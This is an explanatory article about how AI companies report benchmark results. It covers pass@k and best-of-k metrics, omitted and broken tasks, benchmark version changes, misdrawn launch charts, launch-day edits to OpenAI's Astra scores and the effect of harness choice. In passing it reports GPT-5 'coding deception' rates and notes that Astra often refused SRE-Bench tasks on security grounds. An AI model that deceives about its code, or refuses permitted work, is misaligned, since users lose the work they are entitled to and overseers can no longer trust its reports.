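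OpenAI's phrase "within four attempts" describes the 68.7% correctly. But a user would get that score only if they could recognize the right answer, which a private grading program does on SRE-Bench. Astra scored 88.0% on single attempts and 99.2% within four, which is 260 of the 262 binaries. Spence and colleagues found both successful and failed attempts on 69 of those 260, so Astra solved the other 191, or 72.9% of all the binaries, every time. A user who let Astra try four times and then had to choose one answer could score anywhere from 72.9% to 99.2%. The exact figure is unknown because Spence and colleagues did not test a method for choosing.

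OpenAI is less exact about what Astra solved. It says that Astra solved 88.0% of "tasks", but each binary comes with six tasks, and the 88.0% is the share of attempts that completed all six. In a test under public conditions, Sol completed 61.4% of the individual tasks but fully solved only 31.5% of the binaries. OpenAI's wording can only understate Astra's result, since Astra's share of individual tasks must be at least 88.0%.

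A more serious problem is that the SRE-Bench row in OpenAI's table combines scores from two kinds of test. It lists Astra at 88.0%, Sol at 55.9% and Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%. The Astra and Sol scores come from tests that used OpenAI's own Codex harness, without safeguards or a budget limit. The 12.5% matches Opus 5's score in the public test, where Spence and colleagues left safeguards on, gave every model the same simple harness and stopped each run after 500 steps or six hours. Sol scored 31.5% in that test, so its lead over Opus 5 was 19.0 points under the same conditions, compared with 43.4 points in OpenAI's row.

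A label would prevent these mismatches if it named the unit, the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and the test conditions. For Sol, it might read "binaries fully solved, average of four attempts, no safeguards or budget limit".

### The Claude 4 dispute

In 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* calls Opus 4 "the best coding model in the world, leading on SWE-bench (72.5%)". It then reports 72.7% for Sonnet 4 on the same benchmark. Opus 4 therefore did not lead, although the difference is one task in 500, which is too small to show which model is better.

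Another objection came from Clémentine Fourrier, a specialist in model evaluation, who said small print below the results table showed that Anthropic had averaged its scores over ten runs, while the other companies' scores came from one run each. Fourrier compared this to averaging one student's marks from ten attempts at an exam that everyone else sits once.

But averaging ten runs does not raise the expected result if they all have the same expected score. Publishing the best of the ten would have raised it, but Fourrier did not accuse Anthropic of that.

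Averaging does reduce the noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, averaging ten independent runs reduces it to about 0.5. Anthropic's figures were therefore steadier than its rivals', and a rival's single-run score could have been a point or two too high or too low.

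Fourrier accepted most of this and, in the post, praised averaging as better statistics than most companies offer and asked for it for every model, with error bars. The valid part of the complaint is about comparability. A table that mixes averages and single runs should label each, because a two-point lead over a single run may be noise. Bjarnason and colleagues say the same of improvements of two to three points. None of this suggests that Anthropic's 72.5% was too high.

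The table also gave each Claude model a second score, which was higher because it used a different metric. For these "high compute" figures, Anthropic had the model make several attempts at each task in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick one of the rest. This raised Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

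These are best-of-*k* scores, which differ from pass@*k* because only one patch per task counted and the hidden tests played no part in choosing it. They aren't comparable with a rival's pass@1, because they measure a model together with a selector and a larger computing budget. Anthropic describes the method in an appendix but does not give the number of attempts, so readers can't estimate the extra computing used. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation "arguably misleading" because users had no access to the version behind some of the scores. That criticism would have been much stronger if Anthropic had published only the higher figures, but it put both in the table and used the lower ones in the text.

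### Problems left out of the count

Even a plain pass@1 depends on its denominator, the number of tasks counted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the model's score on SWE-bench Verified as 74.9% near the top. Further down, OpenAI says it left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not run reliably on its machines, so the denominator was 477.

Solving about 357 of 477 tasks gives a score close to the published one. On the full set of 500, GPT-5 would have scored between 71.4% (357 solved), if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 76.0% (380 solved), if it had solved them all. In general, a model that solves *s* of the *m* tasks counted, out of a full set of *N*, must score between *s*/*N* and (*s* + *N* − *m*)/*N* on the full set.

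Solving 357 of 477 tasks gives 74.8% and solving 358 gives 75.1%, so no whole number of tasks gives 74.9%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, which would move the two limits by no more than about 0.1 points.

The limits are 4.6 points apart, which can be enough to change a ranking. Anthropic used all 500 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4, whose 72.7% falls between GPT-5's limits. GPT-5's published score is 2.2 points higher, but readers can't tell from the percentages alone which model would have solved more of the full set. OpenAI's older model o3 scored 69.1% on 477 tasks, which corresponds to between 65.9% and 70.5% on all 500, so the omitted tasks can't account for Sonnet 4's lead over it.

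GPT-5's true score on the full set was probably not near either limit. Counting the omitted tasks as failures is harsh, because they had problems running on OpenAI's machines regardless of what the model wrote, but there is no reason to count them all as passes either. Treating the published 74.9% as the full-set score assumes that GPT-5 would have solved the omitted tasks at the same rate as the others. Scoring Sonnet 4 on the same 477 tasks would give a better comparison. Anyone with Sonnet 4's task-by-task results could do this, because OpenAI names all 23 omitted tasks in a footnote.

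A few months before the GPT-5 post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* omitted the same 23 tasks but added that the model's 54.6% "becomes 52.1%" if they count as zero. The GPT-5 post repeats the list of tasks but gives no adjusted score.

Leaving out tasks was common at the time. Epoch AI notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score covered 489 tasks, and that Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500. In the Claude 4 appendix, Anthropic disclosed that its own scores covered 500 tasks and OpenAI's covered 477.

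The 23 tasks were the same for every OpenAI model, so they barely distorted comparisons between those models. A denominator that changes from model to model can distort comparisons much more, as it does in the public SRE-Bench test. Spence and colleagues calculated scores only from runs that produced a gradable result, and Astra often refused the work on security grounds.

| Model | Binaries fully solved | Runs graded | Score on graded runs | Score on all 262 |
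|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 | 181 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 254 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 223 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 | 256 | 12.5% | 12.2% |

Astra leads Sol by 50.8 points on graded runs and by 26.4 on the full set. The full-set figure is closer to what a customer would get, while the graded-run figure is closer to what Astra can do when it attempts a task. The binaries Astra refused may, however, have been harder or easier than the rest. Spence and colleagues warn readers not to treat their percentages as success rates over all 262 binaries.

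Vals AI does count all 262 on its leaderboard and gives zero for any run the agent failed to complete, so the two sets of figures can differ for what appear to be the same runs. For firmware, which has six binaries, Spence and colleagues report that Sol averaged 6.00 tasks out of 6, while Vals AI reports 5.00. Five perfect results and one ungraded run would produce both numbers.

A percentage should therefore appear with its numerator, its denominator and the reason for each group of omissions. "357 of 477, with 23 tasks omitted for technical reasons" takes up little more room than "74.9%" and lets readers calculate the lowest and highest possible scores on the full set.

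### Audits of broken problems

Sometimes faulty tasks stay in the denominator. The score can then be the correct percentage of tasks passed but a poor measure of coding ability. OpenAI's two 2026 audits estimated how common faulty tasks were, and their headline percentages have different denominators.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

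Most of these flaws were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a task from the code-checking tool Pylint fail any patch without a `get_annotation` function, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

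In the summary at the top of the post, OpenAI says that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. That is slightly more than this breakdown supports, because it includes the 5.1% with other issues. Without them, the figure is 54.3%.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though a reader could also take it for a share of the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. It chose the 138 because o3 struggled with them, so the sample probably contained many tasks whose tests reject correct answers and few whose tests accept wrong ones.

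OpenAI ran an automated filter on all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

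| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Judged broken | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

By either common measure, OpenAI found more flaws in Pro than in Verified, even though the published figures of 59.4% for Verified and 30% for Pro make it look as if Verified has about twice as many. This removes Pro's apparent advantage, but it doesn't prove that Pro is the worse benchmark, because OpenAI looked for problems across all of Pro and checked only part of Verified.

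The two reviews of Pro also disagreed about why tasks were broken. The engineers' most common reason was that tests checked too little, a problem they found in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%. Such tests raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. Overly strict tests lower scores, and a misleading prompt can too. In one task, the prompt asks for a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two.

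The best score on Pro shows that models pass some broken tasks. OpenAI puts it at 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum rises to 105. Weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions could explain these passes. The score can't be corrected by subtracting or adding 30%, because some broken tasks raise it and others lower it. A developer would have to report the score again using only the tasks that both reviews considered sound.

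### New versions under an old name

When a benchmark's makers repair faulty problems, they create a new test that usually keeps the old name. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath this way on June 12, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50. The private set that Epoch AI uses for scores shrank from 48 problems to 41.

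GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from 35% to 73% with this revision, which fits 17 of 48 problems solved before and 30 of 41 after. Removing seven problems can explain only a little of the rise, because even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven, its 17 solutions would have been 41% of the new set. Most of the rise must have come from corrected problems, where a right answer had been marked wrong or the question had been faulty.

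Even if GPT-5.5 had gained all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached only 29, or 71%. At least one more solution must have come from elsewhere, perhaps a luckier run or a change of settings. Epoch AI had changed its settings before. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in November 2025 in the amount of text a model could use. The change came with a new version number, and only some of the models were rerun.

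OpenAI labels the FrontierMath row in the Astra post's table "Tier 4 (v2)", but the opening text gives the 98% without a version. A reader who remembers GPT-5.5's score of 35% would think Astra had gained about 63 points. On the revised problems, the gain is about 25 points.

Knowing the version also makes the row easier to check. Four of the five scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41, such as Astra's 97.6% (40 problems). GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% does not, because the closest possible score, 34 out of 41, is 82.9%. Someone may have rounded the score to 83% and later added the zero.

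A footnote can be enough to explain a change in benchmark version. In the developers' post for GPT-5, OpenAI says the scores on Humanity's Last Exam differ slightly from those in an earlier post because the earlier tests used an older version of the benchmark. Without that note, the two posts would seem to contradict each other.

Different subsets cause the same confusion. Epoch AI says its FrontierMath results for o3 may differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. A change of grader can also look like a change in the model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 post gives GPT-4.1 a score of 38.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation, but the GPT-5 post gives the same model 46.2%. The second score comes from a different grading model, which OpenAI considered more accurate. OpenAI had listed both scores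 in the appendix of the GPT-4.1 post and named the new grader in the row label of the GPT-5 table.

One especially complete label in the Astra table is "OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score)". It gives the version and the subset, and indicates that a model can earn credit for part of a task. The text of the post uses only the name "OSWorld 2.0".

An index that combines several benchmarks can change even more with a new version, because its makers can replace whole tests. In October 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which took fourth place on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that version 5 came out the following week and that the model, which had not changed, fell to ninth.

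About 60% of the new index uses questions or answers that Artificial Analysis keeps private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. The fall could mean that Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked higher partly because the earlier questions were familiar. Pearl also gives an explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believes that Chinese companies have put less effort into mathematics and science. The fall fits both explanations. Artificial Analysis could distinguish between them by comparing each model's results on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

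Google named the version when it announced Gemini 4 Carbon the day after the update, saying that Carbon ranks first on version 5.0 of the index with a score of 59. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 61.2, but on version 4.1.1. Without the version numbers, a reader comparing the two posts would conclude that Astra was ahead.

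## Faulty charts and figures changed after publication

Even when a score is carefully labeled, its bar may be drawn at the wrong height, the number above the bar may be wrong, or the score may be changed a few hours after the launch. The launches of GPT-5 in August 2025, Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 all drew complaints about problems like these.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 contained two faulty charts. The first compared scores on SWE-bench Verified. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the chart listed GPT-5 at 74.9%, the older o3 at 69.1% and GPT-4o at 30.8%, but showed the bars for o3 and GPT-4o at the same height. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, which scored 52.8%, was also taller than o3's.

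The chart's numbers were correct, but its bar for o3 was too short. This made GPT-5 look far ahead of o3, when it led by 5.8 points. At the correct scale, o3's bar would have been 2.2 times as tall as GPT-4o's and 92% as tall as GPT-5's. If the other bars were to scale, redrawing o3's would have fixed the chart.

The second chart had the opposite fault, a wrong number above a roughly correct bar. It gave "coding deception" rates (lower is better) of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%, which roughly matches the bars, since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5. Another pair of bars on the same slide, for 9% and 86.7%, was in proportion, which also suggests that the scale was right.

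The misdrawn bar made GPT-5 look better, but the wrong number made it look more deceptive than o3. Together, the errors are weak evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

The bars in OpenAI's charts did not match their labels, so someone probably typed the labels or adjusted the bars separately. Software that draws both from the same table would have made them agree. This fits the account of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who blamed human error and said people had been working late. PC Gamer joked that GPT-5 had made the charts, but gave no evidence and thought incompetence more likely than conspiracy. OpenAI put corrected charts on its website and left the original video online.

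The correction also drew attention to the 23 tasks that OpenAI had left out of its SWE-bench score. Some observers suspected that OpenAI dropped them to beat Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. That is less likely because OpenAI had already left them out for GPT-4.1, months before Opus 4.1 came out. It is still unclear which model would score higher on the full set, because GPT-5's possible scores there range from below 74.5% to above it.

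### Claude Opus 5

The complaints about Anthropic's charts for Claude Opus 5 concerned highlighting and axes. Readers use highlighting to see which model won a row. On FrontierCode, where Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 0.1 points, highlighting the wrong cell would change the apparent winner even though the scores stayed the same.

An axis can also exaggerate a difference. The blogger thezvi remarked in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* that the scale of a FrontierCode graph made the results look more dramatic than they were. If a bar chart compared Opus 5's 53.4% with Opus 4.8's 46.5%, the taller bar would be 1.15 times the height of the other on an axis starting at zero, and about 2.1 times the height on an axis starting at 40%. Shortened axes are common and often useful on line graphs, where readers follow the shape of the line rather than the length of a bar. The scale thezvi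 noticed is therefore a matter of emphasis, unlike a bar whose height doesn't match its label.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggested that the faults came from trusting Claude too much. A reply said that people had made the charts by hand. That reply would be strong evidence if it came from someone who worked on the launch, but its author is unconfirmed, so it can't count as Anthropic's own account. Anthropic's post does not explain how its staff prepared the charts, and readers can't tell from a misplaced highlight whether a person or a model put it there. Both suggestions could be true, since a person could draw a chart and then rely on Claude to check it.

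Anthropic has corrected comparable errors in the Claude Fable 5 system card. Its changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists several changes made on June 11. Figures in three sections had used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The card had also listed maximum effort as Fable 5's best setting on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, when the correct setting was high. Neither entry mentions a change of score, but each error would have led a careful reader to attribute a result to the wrong model or setting.

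### The Astra post on launch day

OpenAI changed scores in the Astra post itself. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. The times below are US Eastern.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 3, shortly after 2 p.m. | OpenAI published the post, then withdrew it |
| 2:23 p.m. | The first archived copy gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5.1 had 87.8% and Sol 83% |
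| 3:11 p.m. | A fifth copy still had Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2% |
| 3:32 and 3:50 p.m. | OpenAI and then Altman posted the link, which returned errors |
| 5:17 p.m. | On FrontierMath, Fable 5.1 was down to 78% and Sol to 80.5% |
| 5:20 p.m. | A sixth copy gave hallucination rates of 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol |
| September 4, 8:12 p.m. | Forlini's article reported hallucination rates back at 4.2% and 12.2%, and both Fable 5.1 and Sol at 83% on FrontierMath |
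| September 5 | Fable 5.1 was back at 87.8% on FrontierMath |

Forlini cites no copy from between 3:11 and 5:17 p.m., so the changes could have come at any point in those two hours. Most readers could not open the post until then, and the version they first saw was especially favorable to Astra in two places. Astra's reported hallucination rate had halved, and its reported FrontierMath lead over Fable 5.1 had doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6.

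OpenAI gave Fortune changing explanations for the delay. It first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage. Finally, it said it could not disclose the reason, but that the delay had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. These changes are a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's other explanations, but they are not evidence about the scores.

The FrontierMath numbers are easier to interpret as counts out of the test's 41 problems. Fable 5.1's 87.8% corresponds to 36 solved, 78% to 32 and 83% to 34. Sol's drop to 80.5% was a difference of one problem, from 34 to 33. Only 42 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place are possible scores on 41 problems. A random typing error would seldom produce one of them, so the 80.5% probably came from an actual run. Fable 5.1's temporary 83% may have too, but it matched Sol's score in the next column, so a copying error is possible.

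Sol's score on OpenAI's own set of recent browser vulnerabilities also changed, from 5.5% in the first version to 11.5% in later ones and back to 5.5% by September 5. Astra scored 39.0%, which is about seven times the lower figure but only 3.4 times the higher one. Scores of 5.5%, 11.5% and 39.0% would fit 11, 23 and 78 successes in 200 attempts, ten at each of the 20 vulnerabilities.

OpenAI has given two accounts of the 11.5%, and they are hard to reconcile. Forlini reports that OpenAI considered going back to 5.5% because the higher result reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. But OpenAI's footnote attributes the 5.5% to the 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort would not face. If the first account is right, 11.5% overstates what customers can get from Sol, whereas the second implies that 5.5% understates it. The footnote is still an improvement because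 readers can see both numbers and choose between them.

### Changes that lasted

Several of the best-known changes on launch day were temporary, but the eight differences below remained on September 5. Zeeb copied many scores into an article dated September 3, so we can look for changes that Forlini did not report. Forlini is the source for the figures on HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, and for Astra's rise on Terminal-Bench. Zeeb's copy confirms that rise.

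| Score | First version | September 5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | +0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 44.5% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 52.6% | +0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | +1.9 |
| Astra, GeneBench Pro | 37.8% | 37.1% | −0.7 |
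| GPT-5.6 Sol, GeneBench Pro | 28.7% | 32.3% | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, computer-use safety with Auto-review (lower is better) | 4.5% | 4.3% | −0.2 |

Only one of the eight changes improved Astra's score. Four improved scores for Anthropic's models, two improved Sol's and one lowered Astra's. On GeneBench Pro, one of the tests in OpenAI's science table, Astra's lead over Sol shrank from 9.1 points to 4.8.

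Forlini suggested that OpenAI must have cared about Astra's 0.2-point gain on Terminal-Bench to have bothered with it. But Fable 5 gained more than ten times as much in the same row. Astra's gain is also about an eighth of the value of one of the 66 tasks, so it isn't useful for judging the model's ability.

Five of the eight comparisons rely only on Zeeb's copy, which has errors in some rows with empty cells. The Terminal-Bench row has no empty cells, and Zeeb's figures for Fable 5.1 and Sol match the later table, so the differences in that row are probably real. The 0.2-point change on the safety test is less certain, because a single mistyped digit could explain it.

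OpenAI's Filipino page gives Claude Fable 5 a FrontierMath score of 90.2%, or 37 solved problems, while the English page gives 87.8%, or 36. The coding tables on the two pages are identical. The Filipino introduction also gives Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99%, although the table below it has 99.9%. The lower figure may be left over from the draft sent to journalists, which had 98.6%. A translated page can preserve a number that the company has replaced elsewhere, but without a date, readers can't tell which number came first.

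### Corrections or score-chasing

OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run. Its spokesperson told Forlini that the company had made fixes so the numbers would be "our best estimate of available model performance". Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, which could explain why rows changed at different times.

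Ordinary noise can explain why two runs give different scores, but not why OpenAI replaced one score with the other. It also explains some changes better than others. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell by 9.8 points, well beyond "a few". But the test is so small that 9.8 points is only four problems, so two runs could still differ by that much, particularly with different settings.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said the updates were unsurprising because the checkpoint, harness, grader and computing limits are all typically still changing in the final days before launch.

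The explanation that scores changed because checkpoints were unfinished fits Astra best, since OpenAI was still preparing it for release. Sol and the Claude models were already available, so their scores must have changed for another reason, such as new settings, another grader, a different run or a copying error.

The hallucination rates suggest a change in the test. Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8, and both later returned to their original values. A different grader or set of questions could have moved both rates, whereas a lucky new run of Astra would have moved only Astra's. In the text, OpenAI says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. If that claim refers to the same test, it fits the original ratio between the two rates (2.9) better than the temporary one (4.7).

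A footnote partly explains the HealthBench changes. Forlini writes that scores for rival models usually come from published leaderboards, but OpenAI says it did its own HealthBench testing of the Claude models, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request to Fable 5.1, OpenAI let Opus 5 answer instead. Adding this fallback after the first scores were published could have raised Fable 5.1's score but not Opus 5's, so something else must have changed too.

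Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised a less innocent possibility, telling Forlini that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that higher scores are "better for their marketing". The industry calls this benchmaxxing. They also complained that Astra's system card gives barely any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is a handful of answers or hundreds.

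The concern is reasonable because OpenAI's rule is to publish the highest score at any effort level, so testing one more level can raise the published score but never lower it. Astra's small gain on Terminal-Bench could have come from testing another level, without anyone deciding to make that row look better.

The lasting changes don't fit the charge of score-chasing well. A company concerned only with Astra's ranking had little reason to raise four Claude scores or to halve Astra's lead over Sol on GeneBench Pro. The launch-day version fits it better, because it already included some of the changes that most favored Astra. OpenAI had reversed the hallucination change by the time Forlini's article appeared, but Fortune may already have been asking about it, so the reversal doesn't show whether OpenAI found the problem on its own.

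### What a revision record can establish

Archived copies show the latest time a score could have first appeared and the earliest time it could have disappeared. They can also show which scores changed together, as the two hallucination rates did. Arithmetic can then distinguish some typing errors from plausible test results. This is all evidence about the publication process, and in Astra's case it suggests that OpenAI published the table before settling on its numbers.

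Intent is harder to establish because an honest correction and a dishonest one can leave identical saved copies of the post. If a score rises from 70% to 72% an hour after launch, the team may have found that the first run used the wrong harness, or it may have run the test ten times and picked the best result. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many runs the company made, when it made them and whether it had decided beforehand how to select the score. A list of changes that mostly favored one model would justify asking for those records, but wouldn't be enough to establish intent without them.

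Archived pages alone cannot settle every dispute, and sometimes an insider supplies the missing evidence. Meta denied reports that it had inflated its Llama 4 model's results in 2025 by testing an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

Companies can reduce the guesswork by publishing their own revision records. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic logs even a correction from 70.7% to 70.6% on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text and images, in an entry dated February 10, 2026 that includes both numbers. The Astra post has no comparable list. Its footnote on Sol explains one disputed score but omits OpenAI's two earlier changes to it.

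A dated note does not always satisfy critics, especially when the correction helps the company. In the launch post for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic replaced a chart of cost and performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. According to the changelog entry dated June 30, 2026, the first chart used a simpler method that underestimated Sonnet 5. The new chart used the method in the system card, including a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). The Decoder updated its article *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) the next day to say that Sonnet 5 now performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

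The software developer Schmalbach objected in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that Anthropic had tampered with the evidence after people had seen it. The old chart's cost axis ended at about $10 and the new one's went to $50, so the new chart showed what Sonnet 5 could do with far more spending. "Tampered" is too strong for a change that Anthropic announced and explained. If the system card already contained the results at launch, Anthropic was also making the post match an existing document, which is less suspicious than running a new test after bad publicity.

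Schmalbach reasonably proposes that Anthropic publish both charts, both sets of data and the exact difference in method, with a dated note. Chen similarly asks companies across the industry to report what changed in a test whenever they revise its score. Anthropic's note gives the date, the reason and the direction of the error, but it doesn't include the old chart or its numbers, so readers need a saved copy to see how far Sonnet 5's score moved.

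## The same model tested with different software and settings

Anthropic's two Sonnet 5 charts show different results for the same model because the testing method differed. Outside testers make this kind of comparison deliberately, keeping the model fixed while they change the software or settings around it and measure how far the score moves. A tester who changes several conditions at once can show that they affected the score, but has to change one at a time to identify the cause.

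### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The score depends on whether a model finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to play, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for long conversations. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens the conversation by compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

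Suppose Astra works out on its tenth turn that a certain button rotates a wall. In the standard harness, it must write that down or it may have to discover it again. In the adapter, the reasoning behind the discovery is still available.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
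| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The best scores with the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels. Within each row of the table, only the harness changes, and the scores differ by 35.9 to 80.5 points. But the adapter differs from the standard harness in two ways, preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize did not report runs with only one of them, so the table can't show which helped more.

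Effort level greatly affected Astra's scores in the standard harness but barely affected them in the adapter, where all six scores fall within 3.2 points. With effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. This suggests that Astra spent much of its computation in the standard harness redoing reasoning it had already done.

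The table also accounts for the 98.6% in OpenAI's draft for journalists. That figure matches the adapter's score at maximum effort, and the published 99.9% matches its score at high effort. OpenAI probably switched from the maximum-effort result to the high-effort one rather than running a new test.

### Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%

OpenAI's launch post lists Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so the row compares Astra and Sol under different conditions. In the standard harness, Astra's lead over Sol is still large, at 54.9 points, but smaller than the 92.1 points in OpenAI's row. ARC Prize's article gives no score for Sol in the adapter, so it doesn't show how the two models compare there.

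OpenAI's footnote to Astra's 99.9% says that Astra ran in a harness "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. It doesn't name the two settings, give the 62.7% or say that Sol ran without the changes. The only clue about Sol is that its score has no footnote mark, whereas both scores have one in the ExploitGym row, where OpenAI lifted the time limit for both of its models. A very attentive reader could infer that OpenAI tested the two models under different conditions on ARC-AGI-3, but not that the harness added more than 35 points.

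The post's opening text gives the 99.9% without a footnote. OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That result also comes from the adapter, but the quotation doesn't mention the adapter.

TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage set 99.9% beside 7.8% without explaining the difference. Its later headline overcorrects, because Astra scored eight times as high as Sol even without the adapter. TNW also argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But customers can use that system too, because the adapter relies on documented features that, as TNW notes, any developer can call.

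A better objection is that rival models might also gain from a harness suited to them. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 could still have scored below 100%, because extra actions lower the score, but the result means 30.2% was far below what it could do.

### Company and outside scores on SWE-bench Verified

Changing the harness usually matters less in coding, but it can still change how models rank. On SWE-bench Verified, switching only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

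In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its own test, replacing the harness, the task environments and the token limits, and then tested key models again. The overhaul raised scores significantly. However, the changelog gives no scores from before and after, and the default graph shows only results from the new setup, so nobody can tell from them how much each of the three changes contributed.

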